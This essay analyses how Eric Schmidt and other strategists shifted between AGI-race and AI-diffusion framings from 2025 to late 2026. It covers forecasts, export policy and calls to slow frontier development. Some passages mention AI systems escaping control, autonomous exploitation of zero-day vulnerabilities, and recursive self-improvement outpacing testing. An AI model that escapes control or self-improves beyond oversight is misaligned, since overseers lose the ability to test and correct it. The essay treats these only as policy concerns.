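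He told them that China had been better at putting AI into everyday products and had focused less on superintelligence. He saw "nothing but open-source leadership in China" and feared that other countries would adopt Chinese models because the leading American ones were closed. His remedy this time was for the government and non-profit organisations to pay for American open-source models. This is a diffusion policy aimed at the rest of the world, where the country whose models become the default gains influence. Like his January column on open-source AI, it is hard to reconcile with the March plan's nonproliferation measures.

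### The Time essay of 11 December

Ten days later Schmidt tried to combine the two framings in a short essay for a general audience, *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race* (Schmidt, 2025), published by Time. He describes the AI race as several overlapping contests. The first is between the United States, which is pushing towards AGI, and China, which expects greater gains from widespread adoption. Another is between open and closed models. He also writes that regulation is stifling progress in the European Union and that the Gulf states are building data centres.

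Schmidt says the stakes of AGI are "immense" because it could shift the global balance of power and bring unprecedented growth. The August essay had mostly treated AGI as a distraction from useful work, so this returns to much of the March view. He gives no date for AGI and does not mention the doubts he had raised with Li.

He argues that the United States can stay ahead in 2026 "only if it competes on all fronts". He says it must solve the electricity shortage that limits computing power if it is to keep its lead in frontier models. He also wants companies to train their workers and make powerful models accessible to small and medium-sized businesses, which is closer to Ding's emphasis on ordinary engineers than anything in the March paper. Finally, he says government, industry and research institutions should work together to regain the lead in open-source AI.

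The essay ends with a warning that America's greatest risk is "winning the AI frontier and still losing the AI era". This is hard to reconcile with the passage on AGI, because a country with a decisive advantage could not lose the era; by definition, its rivals could no longer catch up. The warning makes sense only if leading at the frontier brings no lasting dominance, or if the technology that would bring dominance is still some way off. The second reading fits what Schmidt had said in the autumn, and would mean that the United States could spend years and trillions of dollars at the frontier while China's factories got steadily more productive. He does not say this explicitly, and just before the warning he writes that building the most powerful systems "matters little" if other nations deploy them more effectively, a stronger claim than most people who expected AGI to reorder world politics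 would make.

A recommendation to compete on all fronts also leaves open the hardest question, what to give up. In August Schmidt and Xu had complained that the fixation on AGI was causing the country to miss opportunities elsewhere. The December essay presents frontier research and adoption as separate fronts that the United States can apparently pursue together. Perhaps it can, but money, engineers and electricity are limited, and an official with a fixed budget would learn little from the essay about which to fund first.

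### Checking the adoption figures

Schmidt's main evidence that China's approach is working is a poll by the communications firm Edelman. He reports that 60% of Chinese employees in the poll use AI at least weekly, compared with 37% of American workers, and he calls these early results striking.

The Chinese figure of 60% is unlikely to apply to the whole workforce. China has about 730 million workers, so 60% would mean roughly 440 million people using AI at work every week. In June 2025 the country's official internet statistics agency counted 515 million users of generative AI, including students, pensioners and people who had tried it once. Weekly users at work would have to be about 85% of that total. The comparison is rough, because the count leaves out some older kinds of AI and use kept growing after June. But the 60% more plausibly applies to the kind of employees who answer online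 surveys, who in China tend to be urban and well educated.

The official numbers do support Schmidt in one respect. The total had doubled in six months, so the August essay's description of China racing ahead in adoption was more accurate by December than when he and Xu wrote it.

Weekly use is also an undemanding measure. It counts an employee who asks a chatbot to polish an email every Friday the same as one whose factory has reorganised its production around AI, and in Ding's history the second kind of use decides who gains. Schmidt also overstates Beijing's target when he writes that the AI+ initiative aims for 90% "integration across key sectors by 2030". The government's target is for the penetration of AI agents and smart devices, which is much less demanding.

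### The other essay of 11 December

Schmidt published a second essay on the same day, "The San Francisco Consensus", about the people who expect superintelligence soon. It appeared in a collection for economists and policymakers on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but faster. Project Liberty Institute's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"* (2025), a press release of 11 December, lists his piece among the short "vision essays". Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), the programme for the launch event, names Joseph Stiglitz, Yoshua Bengio and Nick Bostrom among the contributors.

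Schmidt, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), says that AI experts disagree about much, including existential risk, regulation and open models, but that most of the people leading AI development share three premises. They believe ever-larger models will continue to drive rapid progress. They expect this progress much sooner than they once did, and many now foresee superintelligence within two to five years. They are also betting that the benefits to humanity will be unprecedented.

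In *The San Francisco Consensus*, Schmidt then gives reasons to be wary of the builders' beliefs. He compares these beliefs with the Keynesian consensus after the Second World War and the later Washington Consensus on free markets, and observes that such periods always combine observable truth with ideological commitment. Economists eventually revised or abandoned large parts of both economic doctrines. He adds that a widely held view is not necessarily true. Schmidt, who ran Google for most of the 2000s, recalls that many people in Silicon Valley were too optimistic in that decade about the internet's effects on society, before disinformation and mental health problems became apparent.

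It also complicates the lesson he drew in 2017, when he said he had been completely wrong about AI because he had underestimated it. Together, the two mistakes are reasons to take bold technical forecasts seriously but distrust optimistic social ones, which would suggest that powerful AI will arrive fairly soon, with worse side effects than its builders predict.

In the essay, Schmidt also reports that some leading thinkers doubt that large language models offer a plausible route to transformative AI, let alone AGI, and that many Europeans are more sceptical about both the pace and the consequences. He repeats his point that China has concentrated on practical uses. He cites the investor Peter Thiel's complaint that people hoped for flying cars and got 140-character messages, and wonders whether AI will bring flying cars or tiny recipes in the style of Emily Dickinson. But if the consensus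 is right, he writes, the next few years will be decisive, because many experts expect self-improving systems to set off an intelligence explosion.

Schmidt published both essays on the same day in December, so a change of mind is not a plausible explanation for their differences. He may have written them weeks apart, but neither withdraws anything in the other. In both, he takes the same position on China and leaves open whether AGI is near. The essays differ in subject. In Time he set out a policy for the country as a whole, while the Stanford essay covers what AI builders believe and how far to trust those beliefs. If the two had come out five months apart, like the March paper and the August essay, a reader might easily have taken them for another reversal.

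Readers who relied on headlines would have been more likely to make that mistake. Time printed the first essay in its issue of 29 December under the title *How the U.S. Can Lead*, which has no mention of winning or a race. Editors usually choose such titles, so the softer wording is not evidence of Schmidt's views.

### "It's not happening yet"

By March 2026 AI had become much better at programming, and Schmidt was impressed. He spoke that month at the Abundance Summit, which Diamandis runs for entrepreneurs and investors who expect technology to bring plenty for everyone. According to Singju Post's transcript (2026), he said the world was 10% or 15% of the way into the effects of AI.

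Schmidt described a programmer at a start-up he was involved with. At seven in the evening, the programmer writes a specification and a test that the finished software must pass, starts the system, and goes to bed. It finishes at about four in the morning. Schmidt said the same work would once have taken him six months and ten programmers at Google. He also said an AI-written compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run, had convinced him that his own skills were obsolete. He said all of this had happened in the previous three months.

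The system in the story can work unattended because it can test its own results, the property Schmidt had called "scale-free" in his testimony to Congress. Strategy, medicine and diplomacy have no test that a computer can run overnight, so the story is good evidence about software but much weaker evidence about superintelligence.

Schmidt said recursive self-improvement was "not happening yet" and added, "We don't have the science for that yet." He had spent the previous week reviewing research on it and found that scientists disagreed about how to do it. Laboratory tests had worked in limited cases, which he compared to demos. Real self-improvement, he said, would mean telling a system to start, learn everything, discover things and report back, which no system could yet do.

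That definition is much stricter than the one he used in April 2025, when he counted AI-written code at research companies as self-improvement already under way. He sounds more sceptical in the later statement mostly because he changed the definition.

Schmidt then set out San Francisco's argument. A company with a thousand excellent AI researchers builds an AI that can do research. The company can then run as many copies as it has electricity for, perhaps a million, and progress suddenly becomes much faster. His colleagues expected this "superintelligence moment" within two to three years. The March 2025 paper also started with a million copies but assumed they would make progress only ten times faster, a qualification Schmidt left out on stage.

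Schmidt told the audience, "I want to win the AI race", and said the country should do whatever that took. He praised the government for easing energy permits and asked for more immigrants with advanced skills. He also repeated his call for another 92 gigawatts of power. At about $50 billion per gigawatt of data centre, 100 gigawatts would cost $5 trillion, which he thought American investors could raise in five years. He said he had started a data-centre company, and joked that he favoured data centres in space because he part-owned a rocket company.

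Schmidt still supported wider use of AI. He wanted every university to begin the first year with a course on using it, and he worried that China would win the market for cheap robots as it had for electric cars, whose makers already produce motors similar to those in robots. But when he compared American and Chinese strategies, he said that America was more focused on AGI and superintelligence, "which is fine". Seven months earlier, he had complained about that focus in the New York Times.

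### Forecasts that belong to other people

Schmidt gave most of his dates in these months as reports of what someone else believed.

| Occasion and audience | What he attributed to AI builders | What he said in his own voice |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025, investors and officials in Saudi Arabia | Superintelligence in 3 to 4 years | Longer than that, and probably after another breakthrough |
| 1 December, Harvard students | Self-improvement is coming | Self-improvement within 4 years, according to the Crimson |
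| 11 December, Time's readers | | No date for AGI |
| 11 December, Stanford's economists and policymakers | Superintelligence in 2 to 5 years | The consensus may be wrong, but the coming years are decisive if it is right |
| March 2026, Abundance Summit | Superintelligence in 2 to 3 years | Self-improvement is not happening yet |

The builders' forecast seems to have shortened, from 3–4 years in the autumn to 2–3 years in March. A little under half of that change is just the passage of time. The autumn forecast gives a date between late 2028 and late 2029, and the March forecast gives one between early 2028 and early 2029. The expected date therefore became more than half a year earlier, during a period when coding agents improved dramatically.

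When Schmidt makes a statement such as "people in San Francisco expect superintelligence within three years", he is reporting their belief, so the statement is true if they hold it, even if the forecast is wrong. Audiences naturally give the forecast much of his authority, because he used to run Google, knows the people concerned and has chosen to pass their belief on. He can say he gave warning if superintelligence arrives in 2028, but he can also disown the forecast if it doesn't, because he had said that a consensus can be wrong.

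Schmidt's wording helps him argue both positions. He opens the Stanford essay with "we in the AI community", which establishes him as an insider, and then describes what "they" believe. At the Abundance Summit he first distanced himself from the argument with phrases such as "in this thinking", but as evidence for it he described his own astonishment as a programmer. His grammar didn't show where he stopped reporting the argument and started agreeing with it.

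There are good reasons to write like this. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars because of these beliefs, so a government needs to know about them even if they are mistaken. A writer who is unsure about a view may also describe it more fairly by not endorsing it. And the conditional claim, that the coming years are decisive if the consensus is right, is useful even to people who think the consensus is probably wrong.

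The Stanford essay's conditional holds at any probability, so readers cannot tell how likely Schmidt thinks the consensus is to be right. A writer who put that chance at 10% could have published the essay, and so could one who put it at 80%, though they ought to recommend quite different policies. At 10%, a government might fund better monitoring of AI laboratories and otherwise concentrate on adoption, while at 80% it should probably reorganise its defence and economic policy around the possibility.

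Schmidt's few personal statements suggest he expected superintelligence roughly between 2029 and 2035. In July 2025 he expected it within a decade, and in the autumn he thought it would take longer than three to four years. At the Abundance Summit, Diamandis summarised him as expecting it "someplace in this next decade", perhaps in two years and perhaps in five, and Schmidt did not correct him.

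## Other strategists who changed emphasis in 2025, and some who did not

Some people saw Schmidt and Xu's August essay as part of a wider change. On the day it appeared, the political scientist Henry Farrell compared it with a Wired article on American chip controls and his own recent essay in Foreign Affairs. He wrote in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* that the three were "actually of a piece", because each departed from a view of AI and foreign policy that Washington had seemed to hold a year before. Six days later, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) described a similar change among technology executives, including Sam Altman.

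Both writers formed these impressions within weeks of GPT-5's disappointing launch. We can check their impressions by asking the same five questions about what other prominent people wrote before and after the launch. Seven cases are enough to show whether others made a move like Schmidt's, but not how common such moves were, because several of these people attracted attention for seeming to have changed sides.

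### Sacks: a race, but not to superintelligence

Two days after GPT-5 came out, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the whole post, dated 9 August. According to Sacks, the doomers had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the best models had similar benchmark scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different strengths. He expected many specialised applications to share the profits that others thought a single superintelligence would capture. He also thought open models would sell well, because they offered 80% to 90% of the capability at 10% to 20% of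 the cost.

This was good evidence that leads were short in 2025, but weak evidence against the prediction he disputed. In *AI 2027*, for example, the leading company is only months ahead of its rivals until AI takes over most of its research, which doesn't happen before 2027. Both sides would have expected the models of August 2025 to be close in capability.

Sacks also argued, more relevantly, that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, and that people had to prompt them heavily and check the results. A system that needs this much supervision can't run a research programme by itself. Schmidt gave a similar reason for doubt that autumn. But Sacks was describing the models of the time, and he conceded that the situation "could change".

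He talked about a race throughout. In May he defended exports of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia by citing the need to win it, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. In July he co-signed the introduction to the White House's AI Action Plan, which, as Lawfare notes, compares the contest to the space race. The August post twice mentions helping America "win the AI race". In January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported his warning that the country could lose the race through pessimism.

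Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* summarises the July plan as promising overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages to whichever country dominates AI. A month later, Sacks published a post celebrating the absence of a single winner. He could hold both views because the plan was about countries and his post was mostly about companies. But if American companies can match one another's advances within months, Chinese companies can probably match them fairly soon too, and dominance at the frontier would not last, a conclusion Sacks doesn't draw in the post.

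Sacks probably never held the superintelligence framing. Someone who thought superintelligence was near and decisive would be reluctant to put large numbers of advanced chips in the Gulf, even in data centres that American companies helped to run. The policy makes more sense if the race is for customers. When he publicly rejected the superintelligence framing in August, he already seemed to be setting export policy without regard to it. He became clearer about when superintelligence might arrive and whether it would be decisive, but his view of China and his recommendations stayed the same.

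### Altman's objection to the word AGI

In August, Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" (Newsio, 2025). This looked like a bigger retreat, because OpenAI's stated mission is to make sure AGI benefits humanity. In January he had written that the company knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word" (quoted in Maginative, *OpenAI Says it Knows how to Build AGI*). The Daily Upside asked why OpenAI was "seemingly turning tail".

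His other statements make it clear that he had not changed his mind:

- **December 2024.** He guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", according to The Verge's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*. He expected a long stretch between AGI and superintelligence, and thought many of the safety problems would come after AGI.
- **January 2025.** At almost the same time as the confident post, he told Bloomberg that AGI had "become a very sloppy term", as PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reported. Two weeks later, with rumours circulating that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, he told fans to expect less, according to Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*.
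- **June 2025.** He told a business audience that the question of what AGI is mostly "doesn't matter", in a talk covered by AI Magazine (2025). He added that it was much less important whether people declared superintelligence in 2028, 2030 or 2032 than that progress continued at the same rate, AI Magazine reported.
- **December 2025.** In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), he wrote that the company was "almost certain to build superintelligence" within another decade. This was on 11 December, the day Schmidt published his two essays.

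In a CNBC interview in August, Altman objected to the term AGI. OpenAI defined it, according to TIME, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and two experts could easily disagree about whether a given model qualified. Altman also said that definitions didn't matter because of the "continuing exponential of model capability", which suggests he wasn't sceptical about AI progress.

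He also combined the two framings more easily than most strategists. In his January post, he predicted AI agents in the workforce that year and praised putting good tools in people's hands. In December, he called OpenAI's policy of releasing early versions to the public one of its best decisions. Wide use brings OpenAI revenue that pays for research. He said little in these statements about China or about one country gaining a lasting advantage, so it is unclear from them whether his views on those subjects changed.

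### The commission's missing Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) changed its advice much more clearly. The first of the 32 recommendations in USCC's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) was a Manhattan Project-like programme for AGI. In February 2025 two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, were still explaining the idea to Axios (2025). By November, the published recommendations in USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) no longer mentioned AGI.

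However, one of the 28 recommendations is secret. The commissioners counted it among their ten most important, but disclosed only that it concerns "advanced technology competition" with China. It could contain a new version of the AGI project. The membership had also changed. Jacob Helberg, who had promoted the project to reporters in 2024, was no longer a commissioner, though Schriver and Kuiken still were. All 12 members approved the new report, but its omission of the project does not mean that they rejected it.

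The public recommendations on AI are mostly about chips and robots. The commissioners wanted Chinese customers to rent the most advanced permitted chips through the cloud instead of buying them, which would let the seller watch for misuse and cut off access. They proposed a White House task force on autonomous systems, faster approval for self-driving vehicles and medical robots, and retraining for workers who lose their jobs to automation. They complained that China was deploying autonomous systems at scale while the United States remained "mired in pilot programs and bureaucratic delays". Schmidt and Xu had made the same comparison three months earlier.

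The commissioners still expected some technologies to bring a decisive advantage. They warned that a lead in autonomous systems "may prove impossible to recover", and called for a national "Quantum First" goal by 2030 because being first in quantum computing could have irreversible consequences. Quantum computing arguably suits a crash programme better than AGI does, because there is a clear test of whether a machine can break the encryption that protects banks and armies, while people would disagree about whether a system counted as AGI.

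USCC's *Two Loops* (March 2026), a working paper, added a feedback loop to the case for diffusion. Cheap open models let Chinese companies put AI into factories, logistics and robots. These deployments produce specialised real-world data, which the companies can use to improve the next models. The paper suggests that this advantage may compound until American companies cannot easily match it, even if they keep the best benchmark scores. The loop would matter most in physical work, which Schmidt had expected to take AI longer than mathematics or software.

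### Two former officials

Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, gave an interview to Ezra Klein of the New York Times in March 2025. According to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, Buchanan thought transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade and was urging policymakers to take the possibility more seriously. That autumn, he and Tantum Collins, a former National Security Council official, published an essay in Foreign Affairs. They gave no date for AGI and described the technology's path as unpredictable.

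Buchanan and Collins (2025), in *The AI Grand Bargain*, propose that the government help AI companies with electricity, foreign talent and protection from spies, and that the companies help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI. They cite an estimate that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. The estimate comes from Anthropic, which Buchanan advises, as the essay discloses. They illustrate their warning about adoption with the tank, which Britain and France invented in the First World War but Germany mastered first, defeating their armies in 1940.

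The tank example could have come from Ding, although most of the essay's proposals would also help American companies build stronger models. The essay drops the date, but Buchanan and Collins still expect governments to face hard choices about AI "under exceptionally tight timelines". Most of the difference may be because Klein had asked Buchanan about AGI, while the essay argues for cooperation between government and industry. Its proposals on energy, security and military use largely continue what the Biden administration tried to do.

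Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wanted to stay ahead of China well before ChatGPT. In September 2022 he told a summit held by SCSP, Schmidt's think tank, that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. In a memorandum two years later, Biden told national security agencies to make more use of AI. Sullivan later described the administration's approach to China, in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, as "compete like hell" while managing the rivalry so that it didn't become a war. He thought this could work even after very powerful AI arrived.

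Sullivan then wrote *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* with Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who had built AI systems for the government. In the essay, which Foreign Affairs published on 27 January, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) argue that strategists should stop betting on one forecast. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or stay "bounded and jagged", meaning limited for a long time, and very strong at some tasks but weak at others. They also ask whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Each of the three questions has two answers, which gives eight possible worlds.

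| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project; enforce the tightest export controls; seek an agreement on risks |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, allow time for safety, and share access with allies |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Racing | Stay at the frontier and strengthen cyber, biological and military defences |
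| 4 | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build defences; invest in robots and exports |
| 5 | No | Hard | Racing | Fund research steadily and push adoption at home and abroad |
| 6 | No | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for medicine, education, industry and safety |
| 7 | No | Easy | Racing | Make the spread of American systems a pillar of foreign policy |
| 8 | No | Easy | Not racing | Compete mainly on deployment, as countries did over 5G networks |

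*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes eight possible worlds and a way for officials to choose policies when they don't know which one they will face. Officials would start with the world they think most likely and test each policy against it. They would then ask how to limit the damage in the most dangerous worlds, even unlikely ones, and look for policies that work in several worlds or are easy to reverse. More electricity and better-trained engineers would help in nearly all eight, but a Manhattan Project appears only in the first. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that the world was changing, such as a jump in Chinese spending or a fall in the time rivals need to copy a new model.

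Suppose an official puts the chance of superintelligence at 20% and the other two questions at even odds. If the three answers are independent, World One has a probability of 5%. That would hardly justify a crash programme, but it would justify having plans for one. But the answers are not really independent. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, so Worlds Two and Four might not last long.

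Sullivan and Feldman don't say which world they think is most likely, though people disagree about that more than about the advice for each world. In December, Schmidt had recommended competing on all fronts, but Sullivan and Feldman go further by offering a way to decide which fronts to give up. Sullivan's own position changed little. In office he had wanted both a technological lead and wider government use of AI, and in *The Tech High Ground* in May 2026 he again called technology the central front in the rivalry with China.

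### Amodei and the approach of powerful AI

Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not join the August shift in emphasis. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described "powerful AI", a term he preferred to AGI, as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies. He thought it "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. Fortune quoted the 2026 forecast in March 2025.

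He did not think intelligence alone would transform the world immediately. Experiments, clinical trials and laws would slow it down, so he expected powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five or ten years, not a few months. He wanted democracies to gain a lead by restricting their adversaries' access to chips, and then to offer the benefits of AI to countries that joined them.

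*The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, uses the same definition and puts powerful AI as little as one or two years away. His earliest date had slipped by about a year in the 15 months between the essays. He had not softened his recommendations on chips, and he still feared what an autocracy could do with powerful AI. He also complained that political interest had shifted from AI's risks to its opportunities, even though the dangers had moved closer.

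Amodei's emphasis changed more than almost anyone else's here, from the benefits of AI in the first essay to its dangers in the second, including AI systems that escape control, biological weapons, dictatorship and mass unemployment. But his answers to the five questions were nearly the same in both essays, so the change of subject was not a reversal of his position. Amodei also sells frontier models and needs investors to believe in them, so his consistency does not guarantee that his forecast is right.

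### Horowitz and Kahn's case for a marathon

The political scientist Michael Horowitz had favoured the diffusion framing for much longer. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argued that states with enough money and organisational flexibility to adopt military innovations benefit most from them. In 2018 he compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine. He and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, repeated both comparisons in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a September 2025 essay for Foreign Affairs. They argued that Washington should treat competition with China as a marathon. Vandenbroeck reposted the essay online.

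Horowitz and Kahn describe the decisive-advantage argument fairly before raising three objections. Researchers can't agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows what would count as reaching it. The best language models still had many of the faults that models had in 2022, such as shallow reasoning and poor long-term memory. And even a transformative technology still has to be adopted. Nikolaus Otto built his engine in Germany in 1876, but an American company, Ford, was the first to dominate the car market, thanks to its production methods.

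They therefore recommend AI training for public employees, better government data systems and billions of dollars in procurement, especially for the Pentagon. They think successful use by large agencies would make the technology look less risky to companies. They also want the government to expand the National AI Research Resource, which gives universities computing power they could not afford. They still want officials to think about AGI, and point out that research funding and new power plants would bring it closer anyway.

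The technical objection was the weakest, given July's olympiad results and the overnight programming that Schmidt described in March 2026. Horowitz and Kahn also relied on other people's apparent changes of mind. They cited Schmidt's new complaint about superintelligence and quoted Altman as calling AGI "not a useful concept". Altman actually told CNBC that it was "not a super useful term", and he could reject the term while still expecting the technology it describes.

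Their evidence on adoption is more persuasive. They cite estimates that more than 80% of AI projects fail to deliver results and that 88% of pilots never reach production, which supports the claim that use is the bottleneck. But these failures may also mean that many of the available models weren't yet good enough for the work, in which case better models would increase adoption more than training courses.

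Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in May 2025, in an article highlighted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), that treating AGI as a milestone was "seductive but misguided". The disagreement over what counts as AGI matters for a policy of reaching it first, but less for the underlying danger, because an AI that did most AI research could give its owner a large lead whether or not anyone called it AGI.

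Sullivan and Feldman's essay has the best reply to Horowitz and Kahn, although it doesn't mention them. A government can think superintelligence unlikely and still lose badly by ignoring it. Segal similarly writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that if larger models continue to improve at predictable rates, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years and transform American strategy. Electricity and engines, like Ding's machine tools, are poor guides to a technology that may improve itself. Horowitz and Kahn could answer, correctly, that their policies would help in most of the eight worlds. The dispute would then be about how much to spend on the remaining ones, which Horowitz and Kahn say little about in their essay.

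### Who moved, and when

| Author | Texts compared | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks | May 2025 to January 2026 | Openly rejected a rapid takeoff | The race with China; exports |
| Altman | December 2024 to December 2025 | Nothing substantial | Expected superintelligence; disliked the term AGI |
| USCC | November 2024 to March 2026 | No public AGI project; more on robots and deployment | Fear of a lasting Chinese lead |
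| Buchanan | March to autumn 2025 | Gave no date; more on electricity and military use | Urgency; close ties between government and industry |
| Sullivan | September 2022 to January 2026 | Planned openly for several futures | A lead over China and wider use of AI |
| Amodei | October 2024 to January 2026 | From benefits to dangers | Powerful AI soon; democracies must lead |
| Horowitz, with Kahn in 2025 | 2010 to September 2025 | Nothing substantial | Adoption decides who gains |

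Three of the seven moved towards the diffusion framing, all between August and November 2025. Only the commission publicly dropped a major recommendation. Sacks and Buchanan changed their emphasis, but neither withdrew any of his own forecasts. None of the seven moved towards the superintelligence framing in those months.

Schmidt's August essay was therefore typical in its direction and timing. But he went further than the others, none of whom helped write leading statements of both framings, let alone within six months. He also returned to the superintelligence framing sooner. In March 2026, he told the Abundance Summit that America's focus on superintelligence was fine, while the commission was still writing about Chinese factories and open models.

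## April to December 2026: superintelligence returns to the centre

In March 2026 Schmidt said on Moonshots with Peter Diamandis that nobody had achieved recursive self-improvement yet. By the end of November people were sharing a clip in which he said it was happening that month. Between the two remarks, AI companies reported that models were doing a growing share of their research, several company leaders supported slowing frontier AI development, and a mathematician working with an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis.

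These events brought superintelligence back to the centre of strategic writing, but the argument had changed. In 2024 Aschenbrenner and the congressional commission wanted the United States to reach AGI first. By autumn 2026 the best-known writers were mostly asking how people could keep control of such systems, and some of them wanted limits that China would accept too.

### Claude Mythos and the first calls to slow down

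Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which appeared in April, made one part of the superintelligence framing much less hypothetical. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes it as able to find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) on its own and at scale. On 15 April the Council on Foreign Relations published an article by Gordon Goldstein giving six reasons to see Mythos as an inflection point for global security.

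Narayanan and Kapoor had left military AI out of their 2025 essay, and their account of slow adoption doesn't fit a hacking tool like Mythos well, because it can harm people who haven't adopted it. But Mythos was still far from superintelligence, and a lead in hacking lasts only until someone else trains or steals a similar model. Mythos was good evidence that frontier models matter for national security, but it did little to show that whoever builds the best one will dominate everyone else.

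Over the summer, attention moved from what the models could do to how companies were building them. In June Anthropic asked AI laboratories, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, 2026). On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many signatories presumably owned shares in the companies they wanted to be able to slow, which makes the letter more persuasive than an executive's forecast.

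Executives were also telling investors about self-improvement. At a Berkeley conference that summer, Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called it the core case for the whole industry's spending. 鲍 put Google's spending on data centres and equipment that year at about $200 billion in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Sekhon admitted that revenue from AI did not yet justify such sums, and said the technology was far from true self-improvement, in which a model would redesign its whole architecture and build a new model by itself. But he thought this would probably arrive within a few years. Two other speakers, Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI, said 2027 or 2028.

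Sekhon's candour about revenue makes the forecast harder to weigh, because if today's products cannot pay for the data centres, a company needs its investors to believe in something much bigger. That belief could still be true, and *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) found that people building AI feared a violent acceleration even as they hoped to profit from it. In late September, a group of AI pioneers warned that the world was not ready for a rapid "intelligence explosion" and that the window for action might close (Olson, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, 2026).

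### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei had argued since 2024 that democracies should gain a lead in powerful AI and keep it. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published on 30 November, he proposed legislation that would require frontier laboratories to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. It would also let the government block dangerous training runs. He still opposed a general pause.

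The most unusual item was a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger new model could help to build the next one. The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement. If each model speeds up work on its successor, the time available for testing shrinks with every generation, and a compulsory delay sets a minimum. 凤凰网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a sceptical Chinese account of the autumn's claims, notes that Altman also called for a gradual cap on the intelligence of such systems. His language had been much more relaxed in June 2025, when he wrote in his essay "The Gentle Singularity" that the takeoff had started.

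A delay of two or three months is large compared with America's lead over China, which Schmidt put at about six months in 2026. If every wait delayed American progress by its full length, two waits of 90 days or three of 60 would use up that lead. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because companies could keep using their older models and already spend time on testing. In an October interview with Norges Bank Investment Management, summarised in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), Schmidt said a frontier model takes about six months to build and another two to test. Much of Amodei's wait could overlap with those two months of testing.

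Even so, a country loses some of its lead each time it slows down alone, so a policy of slowing AI development at home soon raises the question of what China will do. In 2024 Amodei wanted the lead to protect democracies. By late 2026 he was willing to give up part of it for safety, a bigger change than his earlier shift from writing about benefits to writing about dangers.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, still an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". The accusation has some merit, because large companies can afford inspectors and risk assessments more easily than small ones can. But the waiting period would set back the leading company most, and in 2026 that was often Anthropic. Sacks's objection also fit his August 2025 post, in which he dismissed a rapid takeoff and celebrated close competition between companies.

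### Wang's essay after the Riemann proof

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (2026).

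Schmidt had told Congress in April 2025 to expect the fastest progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The proof confirmed this for mathematics, and went further than hardly anyone would have predicted then. Like the overnight programming he described in March, it is much weaker evidence about work that no computer can check. It was also unsettling that a computer had verified the theorem before most mathematicians understood why it was true. Alpöge still planned to explain the argument in talks and a written account.

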